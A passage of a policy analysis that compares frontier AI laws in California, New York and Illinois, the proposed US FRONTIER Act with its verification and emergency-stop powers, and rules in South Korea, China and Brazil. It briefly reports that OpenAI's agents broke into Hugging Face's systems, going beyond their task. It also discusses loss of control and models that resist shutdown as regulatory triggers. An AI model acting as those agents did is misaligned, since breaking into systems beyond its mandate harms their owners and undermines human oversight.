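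Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) is stricter, but its obligations fall on the auditors. It requires the same agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the independence rules bar an auditor from assessing its own work, negotiating for a job with the client during the audit, or assigning anyone who held a relevant position at the client in the previous 12 months. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards on independence. The agency can remove other auditors from the register for breaking the rules.

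California will therefore have rules for auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one, while Illinois requires the audit but has no register of approved auditors. Developers could hire California's designated organizations for their Illinois audits, but the dates do not fit well, because Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria are due and a year before California's register has to open.

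### No licence and no power to stop a release

None of the three main laws requires a developer to get a licence for a model, or creates a power to stop a release. New York and Illinois come closest, because a developer must file the disclosure statement and pay a share of the costs to operate there. But the statement is about the company and its owners, and neither act tells officials to assess a model's safety before accepting the filing or lets them reject it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, on top of what the company owes. That adds up to $365,000 a year, a trivial amount for a business of this size.

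Suppose a developer's own tests found that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the developer released it anyway. The developer would have to publish a summary of the results by the day of release, perhaps with the dangerous details removed. The Attorney General could sue for a penalty if the developer's framework ruled out such a release. If the framework allowed it, even because of a last-minute change, the release itself would break none of the three laws.

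The acts leave other legal remedies in place, so an attorney general could still ask a court to intervene under more general laws. That would be slower and much less certain than using a power written for the purpose.

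## Will the United States Congress pass a frontier AI law, and would it override the states?

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law and probably won't before its current term ends in January 2027. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from developing or using a dangerous model, a power that California, New York and Illinois left out of their laws. As introduced in July 2026, the bill would also override much of what those states require. Democrats won both chambers in November, and one of the bill's two main authors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. President Trump has spent a year trying to get rid of state AI laws, and he could veto a bill that protects them.

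### How the White House and Congress have tried to stop state laws

Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. Republicans in Congress first tried to do this for AI in 2025, with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws inside a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The vote is limited evidence of how Congress would treat a federal frontier law, because the moratorium would have blocked state laws without putting federal rules in their place. A second attempt, through the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

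Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement under which existing federal regulation would displace some state AI laws.

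Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law. He is right about the president's order, which can direct federal lawyers and withhold some money but cannot cancel a state statute. An agency can sometimes preempt state law, but only with powers that Congress has given it. The task force could still win in court by showing that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. By late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a ruling.

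Political pressure has done more than litigation to block or weaken state AI laws. In February the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required safety plans and incident reports, much like California's law. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Despite the pressure, New York finished its frontier law in March and Illinois passed one in July.

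Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 dealt with the government's own access to models. It asks some companies to let the government review a frontier model for 30 days before release, according to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Because the order rules out mandatory licensing, only Congress could make the review compulsory.

### The June draft and the July bill

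Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. One provision would have established the federal body that evaluates AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in statute and given it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

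The draft is best known for its three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, among the critics of the freeze. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court.

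Press reports disagree about whether the draft would have overridden the existing frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says it would not have. Tech Times reports that the laws would have been "federalized", citing a document from Trahan's office that also names two other California laws the draft would have displaced, at least in part. The second account is more credible because Trahan co-wrote the draft.

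On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the same broader framework. People still confuse the two bills. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia criticized the three-year freeze as if it were in the FRONTIER Act (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

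| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would block | Laws specifically about developing AI models | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| How long | Three years | No time limit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

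The July bill narrowed the range of subjects on which states could not legislate, but made the ban permanent. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in the debate, and his objection is stronger against a permanent ban.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill creates three tiers. A frontier developer becomes "large" or "very large" depending on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives each tier its own duties on top of those of the tier below:

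| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Frontier | Publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. |
| Large frontier | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Department of Commerce, report on risks from internal use and hire an auditor every year. |
| Very large frontier | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed "independent verification organization". |

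The duties in the first two tiers closely follow the state laws, but the bill is stricter in several places. A company that blacks out part of a published document would have to send the full version to the department, whereas California only requires it to keep a copy. Each day of a continuing violation would carry a separate penalty of up to $1 million, so a company that ignored its framework for a month could owe about $30 million.

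The bill also covers more incidents than SB 53, because a theft of weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report July's attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of its agents.

The verification organisations are the most original part of the bill. Unlike the Illinois auditor, they would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. The process has five steps:

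1. An organisation applies to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for a licence. It has to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it will test developers' safeguards.
2. A very large developer hires a licensed organisation and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the organisation sends its findings and recommended corrections to the developer and the department at the same time.
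4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or will do. The organisation then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer passes this opinion to the department.
5. If the organisation decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The organisation would apply a test of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The state laws contain no such test. The bill does not specify how to weigh benefits against risk, which could be very hard. For example, a model might speed up medical research but also make a deadly pandemic slightly more likely. Two competent organisations could reach opposite conclusions about such a model, and its developer would have reason to hire the more lenient one.

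Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this verification model, argues that competition will help, because verifiers can keep improving their methods while the government removes those that do poor work. The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict, because one can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would be the main penalty for careless work, and it might come only after the harm.

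A developer might also reject the advice, because the bill requires it to answer the recommendations but not to carry them out. The Under Secretary could add that requirement by regulation. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first usable licence to hire an organisation. If the department used all its time, the first assessments might not begin until at least 18 months after the president signed the bill.

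### How the Commerce Secretary could stop a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the whole model or only some users, purposes or means of access. For example, the Secretary could leave a model on sale but forbid the company from running it as an autonomous agent on its own network.

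The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing before the Secretary or a hearing officer, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. A provisional order would last at most 45 days.

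A final order requires a written finding with the facts behind it. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, with a new finding each time. A company that disobeys could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys could go to prison for up to ten years. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but until one is issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore stop a model for about six weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence justified doing so.

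This power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large damage. A Secretary could argue that only the risk has to be present, even if the catastrophe might be years away. On that reading, the government could act much earlier than Fathom fears. But a court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", especially since the section's title refers to emergency orders.

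The decision would belong to the Secretary, a politician whom the president can dismiss at any time. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could reject the advice. There are some protections against abuse, including a duty to send Congress a copy of every order within three days. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating how the present Secretary, Howard Lutnick, handled a case involving chip exports. Some of those Democrats may hesitate to give his office power over every frontier model.

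The bill would also bar the president and other federal officials from using another law to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly referred to Section 8. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but it could also slow the government's response to a real emergency if a court read Section 8 narrowly.

The Secretary would largely lose control of a model once its weights were published. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly works with them to evade it. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. But it probably would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone, and the developer could not retrieve that copy.

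### What would remain of the state laws

As introduced, the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three blocked subjects. The meaning of "new" is unclear. The LessWrong post *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office* describes the clause as stopping states from passing new laws, which would leave SB 53 in force. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is "aimed at" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The word "enforce" supports that broader reading, since states enforce laws they already have. Congress should settle the question in the text, because otherwise companies and states will probably spend years arguing about it in court.

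On the broader reading, California could no longer require safety frameworks or incident reports, and Illinois could no longer require annual audits. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 and SB 315 would probably survive, as would a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, because both are outside the three blocked subjects. California's new register of AI auditors might also survive, because its duties fall on the auditors. General consumer, criminal and privacy laws would remain, along with laws that protect children from AI systems.

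The preemption clause covers more companies than the federal duties that would replace the state laws. Those duties apply only to frontier developers, but the clause protects any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a smaller company's model became dangerous, a state could not require the company to have a safety framework, even though the federal law would not require one.

The preemption clause also has no start date, so it would ordinarily take effect when the bill became law, a year before developers would need a federal safety framework. The department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. If it never appointed the Under Secretary, companies could be free of the state reporting rules with no working federal channel to replace them. Congress could fix this with one sentence that delays preemption until the federal rules apply.

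State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcing the federal law, since they could choose to receive the reports and could sue for penalties. But if the federal attorney general sued a company over the same violation, the state would have to stop its case and could resume it only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A federal government that wanted to protect a company might therefore sue it and settle for a small penalty.

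### Rival proposals

Most of the rival proposals would allow a dangerous model to be stopped, but they differ on who would decide. A Senate draft reported in September would place a duty of care on developers and include a power to block models. Under a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, only a judge could halt a model. After critics objected, Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a separate bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, targeting models that can improve themselves.

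| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | The model presents a present or impending catastrophic risk. |
| Senate draft | The government | The draft includes a power to block models and a duty of care. |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A judge | A court has to order the halt. |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | AI systems have caused one of certain catastrophic incidents. |
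| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the act itself | The model counts as superintelligence, or a new agency does not yet exist. |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Congress, through the act itself | The model can improve itself and federal safeguards are not yet in place. |

If a judge made the decision, it would not depend on the president's relations with the company. An anxious public might also find it harder to push a court into a needless ban. Judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours, so the usual objection that courts are slow is less serious than the problem of evidence. If the government must prove that a model would probably cause a catastrophe, it may not succeed until the model has almost caused one. Whether it could succeed sooner would depend on how much proof the statute required and whether the government could examine the model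 before going to court.

The Sanders-Casar bill avoids that problem, but its scope depends heavily on its definition of superintelligence. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a human tries to shut the model down. Developers already use their models for AI research, and OpenAI's agents showed they could enter secured systems when they broke into Hugging Face. The ban would therefore cover models that companies sell today if meeting any one criterion were enough. If a model had to meet them all, a developer could try to escape the ban by making sure its model failed one.

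The pause on development would apply whether or not a particular model was dangerous. Supporters can reasonably reply that nobody knows how to test for the dangers of a system more capable than people. But the bill would stop work only under American jurisdiction, and the pause could become a long ban if Congress were slow to create the agency.

Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. In his November essay, he asked for evaluators inside each company. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this request, since a verification organisation could see staff and systems but wouldn't have to be there permanently. The July text contains none of the limits on self-improvement that he also wants.

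### One national rule or many?

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor of the bill, argues that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China overtake the United States. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said at the December debate that companies need consistent requirements nationwide. He warned that states could define AI products differently and that smaller businesses would be least able to afford dealing with the differences.

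These complaints are reasonable for AI law as a whole. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The complaints are much weaker for frontier laws, because only three states have passed one, the three laws are very similar, and they apply to a few of the richest companies in the world. Schruers's example of a conflict came from online safety, where some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. The FRONTIER Act would not override those laws.

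CCIA's chief economist also estimated that preempting the patchwork of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if those assumptions are right, a bill that removes only a few duties on frontier developers could produce little of that money.

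The better argument for a national law is that a catastrophe would not stay inside one state. The federal government also has intelligence agencies, classified information about weapons, and the authority to deal with other countries. A state might order a company to stop offering a model to its residents, but it would struggle to stop training elsewhere. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wants to keep state power over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, much of which the July bill already protects.

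Defenders of state power reply that Congress has had years to act and has not. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the FRONTIER Act supports this view, since its 72-hour deadline, disclosure statements and annual audits all appeared in state laws first. If the moratorium had passed in 2025, Congress would have had much less to copy. Supporters of a national rule could answer that state experiments should end once it is clear what works, but most of these laws are too recent for that to be clear.

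The states' other strong argument is that a federal ceiling would depend on one administration. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". If the Commerce Department wrote weak rules or failed to enforce strong ones, no state could compensate. The July bill partly addresses this criticism by requiring the department to review its framework rules every year and letting states enforce the federal law, but neither measure would help much if the rules were poor.

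Congress could compromise by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further. Trahan proposed this "floor preemption" on 19 November in a summary of her rewritten bill. It would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one, but deciding which those are would be difficult. For example, California allows more time for incident reports than the July bill does, but it also protects whistleblowers. A court could compare the laws one duty at a time, which would keep California's whistleblower rules and replace its deadline. If it compared whole statutes, it might find either law more protective.

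A federal floor would give industry less certainty, since any state could still add a stricter rule. Companies would at least have the same minimum duties everywhere, and they might persuade some states that further laws were unnecessary. Butler would rather Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law as they ordinarily do. States would have less reason to exceed a federal law that strong.

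### After the midterm elections

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is a mandate to act on AI, but it does not show that voters want a frontier law, because many were worried about data centres.

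The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to become law before the new Congress meets in January. A September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but Congress was more likely to use its remaining weeks to restrict chip exports through the annual defence bill. Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors will have to introduce a new version in 2027 if this one fails.

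That version may come from Trahan alone. Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she might go ahead without him. Besides floor preemption, she would broaden incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. This moves towards Amodei's position, though disclosure would not limit such work. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

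The House could pass a bill like this with Democratic votes. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. A bipartisan bill would help win these Republican votes, so Obernolte's absence makes them harder to get.

Floor preemption makes Trump less likely to sign a bill, because he wants a national standard to remove state laws he considers burdensome, and Trahan's version would keep the strictest ones. The July bill offered him more, but the new Democratic majority may not accept a permanent limit on states that its own party governs. A deal might override state laws only where federal rules were already in force and at least as strict. Companies would then have one set of frontier safety rules, with no gap in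 coverage, but the president would have to accept real federal duties in exchange.

Congress will have more members who want to write such a law. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, won a House seat and proposes independently verified safety standards, with fines for breaking them. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus already has more than two dozen members, with co-chairs from both parties. It is less clear which committee would be in charge. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority.

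States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments, and some Republicans are also interested in frontier AI laws. In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, four months after the White House attacked his bill. He plans to reintroduce it in Utah's coming session.

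## What have South Korea, China and other governments enacted, promised or dropped?

Since 22 January 2026, South Korea has required developers to manage the risks of the most powerful AI systems, but when the law took effect the government believed that no system in the world was powerful enough to qualify. China has no law on frontier models, though companies there must register most AI services they offer to the public. Brazil's Senate has passed a bill with duties for general-purpose AI and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Canada and Australia proposed rules and dropped them, while Japan and India chose not to impose binding rules on developers.

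### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, seven months after Seoul hosted the summit at which companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The act left much of the detail to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but published it only on 8 September, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026). DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* dates the final decree to 21 January 2026, the day before companies had to follow it.

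More than 80% of the act's provisions promote the AI industry, according to Kim Kyeong-man, who heads AI policy at the ministry (ZDNet Korea, *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"*, 2026). The rest place duties on companies in three areas.

| Category | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Systems that produce text, images, sound or video | Tell users in advance and label the output |
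| High-impact AI | Systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, in fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending | Manage risks, protect users and keep people in charge |
| High-performance AI | The most powerful systems | Carry out the safety duties in Article 32 |

Article 32 is the part that resembles a frontier AI law. It requires a company to do three things:

1. It identifies, assesses and reduces risks throughout the system's life cycle.
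2. It sets up a system for managing those risks, which includes monitoring and responding to safety incidents.
3. It reports to the ministry on what it has done.

These duties are close to those in California's SB 53, but companies report to the ministry and don't have to publish the reports under Article 32. Article 32 also names no particular dangers, whereas the EU's code of practice lists four and the American states define catastrophic risk in detail. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, criticizes the act for relying on reports about process instead of checking how systems perform. That criticism is fair to Article 32, which sets no limit on the risk that may remain when a company releases its system.

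The more precise rules are in ministerial notices. According to the law firm Baker Botts, these rank below the act and the decree but above non-binding guidelines. A draft notice from September 2025 would have required a report within seven days of a serious incident, as well as an annual report. The seven-day deadline falls between New York's and California's.

South Korea's safety duties took effect three weeks after SB 53 and after the EU's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which had applied since August 2025. But South Korean officials presented their country's duties as a world first, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

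### Does Article 32 cover any model?

A system has to meet three conditions, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026): it must be trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, use cutting-edge technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on basic rights. Two days before the act took effect, Kim Kyeong-man told reporters that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the test. He called the duty a precaution against much more powerful future systems.

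Training compute alone probably doesn't explain that answer. Outside researchers had estimated in 2025 that xAI used more than 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4. The ministry must either have doubted such estimates or relied on the other two conditions, which depend heavily on its judgement.

Kim's statement also came before the models that caused the most alarm in 2026. One was Anthropic's Mythos, which found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mythos almost certainly uses cutting-edge technology, but the ministry would still have to establish how much compute went into it, which companies rarely publish, and decide whether it threatened people's rights. There is no sign that the ministry has put Mythos or any other model in the category.

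Companies' questions suggest that the act has mattered mostly for other reasons, such as its transparency duties. Of the 461 online enquiries the ministry's support desk had received by late September, 212 concerned those duties (Cho, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

Article 32's safety duties will probably apply to American developers before Korean ones. In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told President Lee Jae Myung that South Korea could build a model as capable as Mythos if it had enough chips. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *배경훈 부총리 "한국도 미토스급 AI 만들 수 있다···'모두의 AI'는 12월부터 제공"* reports that the companies in the national foundation model project each received 735 graphics processors, and Bae thought they would need 10,000 each. If the government provides that many, the first Korean model covered by Article 32 may be one the government funded.

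The act requires foreign companies without an address in South Korea to appoint a local representative if they meet any of three criteria: worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million), Korean sales of at least 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in the country. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) names OpenAI and Google as meeting the criteria. A representative gives officials someone to contact, but the ministry still needs the developer's cooperation to learn how a model was trained.

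### Small fines and a long grace period

The ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, for failing to appoint a representative, not telling users in advance that they are dealing with high-impact or generative AI, or ignoring an order from the ministry. DLA Piper's account shows that breaking Article 32 is not itself a ground for a fine. If a developer neglects its risks, the ministry has to investigate and order it to correct or stop the violation, and can fine the developer only if it disobeys.

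As written, the power to order a company to stop is stronger than anything in the three American state laws. If the ministry treated releasing a system without a proper risk assessment as the violation, it could perhaps order the company to withdraw that system. But for a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the fine for ignoring the order would be at most 0.003% of that revenue. A large developer would be more likely to obey to keep its reputation and its Korean customers than to avoid the fine.

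Lee wants higher penalties and compares the Korean maximum with the EU's €35 million, but that figure applies to banned uses of AI. The EU's fixed amount for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million, still more than 800 times the Korean maximum.

For now, companies face almost no penalties. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but agreed to suspend fines. The grace period lasts at least a year, so it could end on 22 January 2027. Until then, the ministry will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. This also makes it harder for officials to find out whether a model falls under Article 32, because they will rarely open an investigation to request a developer's training records before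 something goes wrong.

In a December 2025 survey that Lee cites, 98% of 101 Korean AI startups said they were not ready to comply, so small companies had good reason to ask for more time. But their lack of readiness is a weak reason to suspend enforcement against frontier developers, which have large legal departments and already have to meet similar duties in Europe and California. The ministry could have given startups a grace period and enforced Article 32 from the first day.

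The Korea Herald reports that the government may extend the grace period, depending on international standards and market conditions. Lee would prefer the government to enforce the act in phases, as the EU did.

### What South Korea has done since the summer

The South Korean government has not become more willing to slow AI down since the incidents of 2026. In September, as other countries debated Amodei's proposal to pace frontier AI development, Bae said South Korea was in no position to slow its own. He spoke instead of taking responsibility for speed. Seoul Shinmun's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과… "한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026) reports that the ministry was revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and hoped to finish in January 2027. Those guidelines cover particular uses of AI, so the revision would not change the duties of frontier developers.

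Some members of the National Assembly want to go further. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August. Two of them bear directly on frontier models:

- Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed letting the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety.
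- Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party and 11 colleagues proposed that companies define in advance what an AI agent is allowed to do, and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

Kim Hyun's group introduced its bill on 25 June, more than two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The bill addresses the right problem, since those agents went well beyond their task. Kim Sung-won's bill would change more, because it would let the state designate a model for its dangers to the public, while Article 32 requires both a large amount of training compute and a threat to basic rights. By early August, both bills were early in the legislative process.

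On 6 November South Korea's presidential committee on AI strategy approved common principles for AI legislation. According to Segye Ilbo's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*, members of the current National Assembly had introduced 477 AI bills by 19 October, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous one. Ministries must now consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before they propose new ones. This does not apply to defence and national security, which the act does not cover and for which the government plans separate legislation. The committee also set up a task force on superintelligence, which is to propose ten projects by June 2027.

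Ten days later, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, said that the act left it unclear which companies had which duties, and that it lacked adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The amendment that the cabinet approved in October requires publicly funded projects to share their training data from April 2027 (Lee Kyung-tae, 2026, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*), but it deals with neither of the problems Kang raised.

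### How China controls models without a frontier law

China regulates what companies offer to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Officials have applied this test broadly, so most public chatbots have to go through the process:

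1. The company checks its training data and tests its service against a national standard. It has to put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer.
2. The company sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, which can test the service itself.
3. The provincial office passes the application to the national regulator, which can accept it, ask for changes or refuse.
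4. The CAC adds accepted services to a public list, which already contained hundreds of names by 2025.

A company that builds a product on a registered model can usually follow a simpler local procedure. The system works much like a licence, though officials call it registration. A company that offers a covered service without registering may be ordered to suspend it.

The standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy, infringement of intellectual property, and content that undermines state power or socialist values. A model could pass the tests without anyone measuring whether it can break into a computer network or escape human control.

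The Interim Measures also exclude AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public. If a Chinese company trained a model that could help design a biological weapon but kept it for its own researchers, the company would not need to register it, while a simple chatbot that recommends restaurants might need to go through the whole process. A law based on capability would instead cover the dangerous model from training or first internal use and exempt the chatbot.

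China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding the law's first mention of AI, effective 1 January 2026. Under the new article, the state is to support research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is a basis for later rules and places no specific duties on developers by itself.

The Chinese documents that do discuss frontier risks are voluntary. The national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for frontier developers that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, much as American companies'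 safety frameworks do.

China's State Council, its cabinet, listed a draft of a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) translates a separate draft by Chinese legal scholars. That draft would create a category of "critical AI" with stricter duties. The category would include foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters or use. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, collected in October 2024, lists the text as proposed, not enacted. The scholars' draft has no official status, so it is better evidence of what Chinese lawyers were discussing than of what the government plans.

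The lack of a statute limits the Chinese government less than it would limit the American government. Officials can summon a company's managers, and few companies would refuse a request from the CAC. But because this control is informal, outsiders such as foreign governments have no published duties or reports to check if they want to know whether China restrains its most capable models.

### Brazil's bill

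Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. It is a general AI law modelled partly on the EU's, with banned uses, high-risk uses and separate duties for general-purpose and generative AI. Developers of general-purpose systems with systemic risk would have more to do before a commercial release. They would have to:

- describe the model and document the tests they used to find foreseeable risks
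- record the risks that they could not remove
- use only training data that they collected and processed lawfully, and publish a summary of it
- try to reduce the system's energy use
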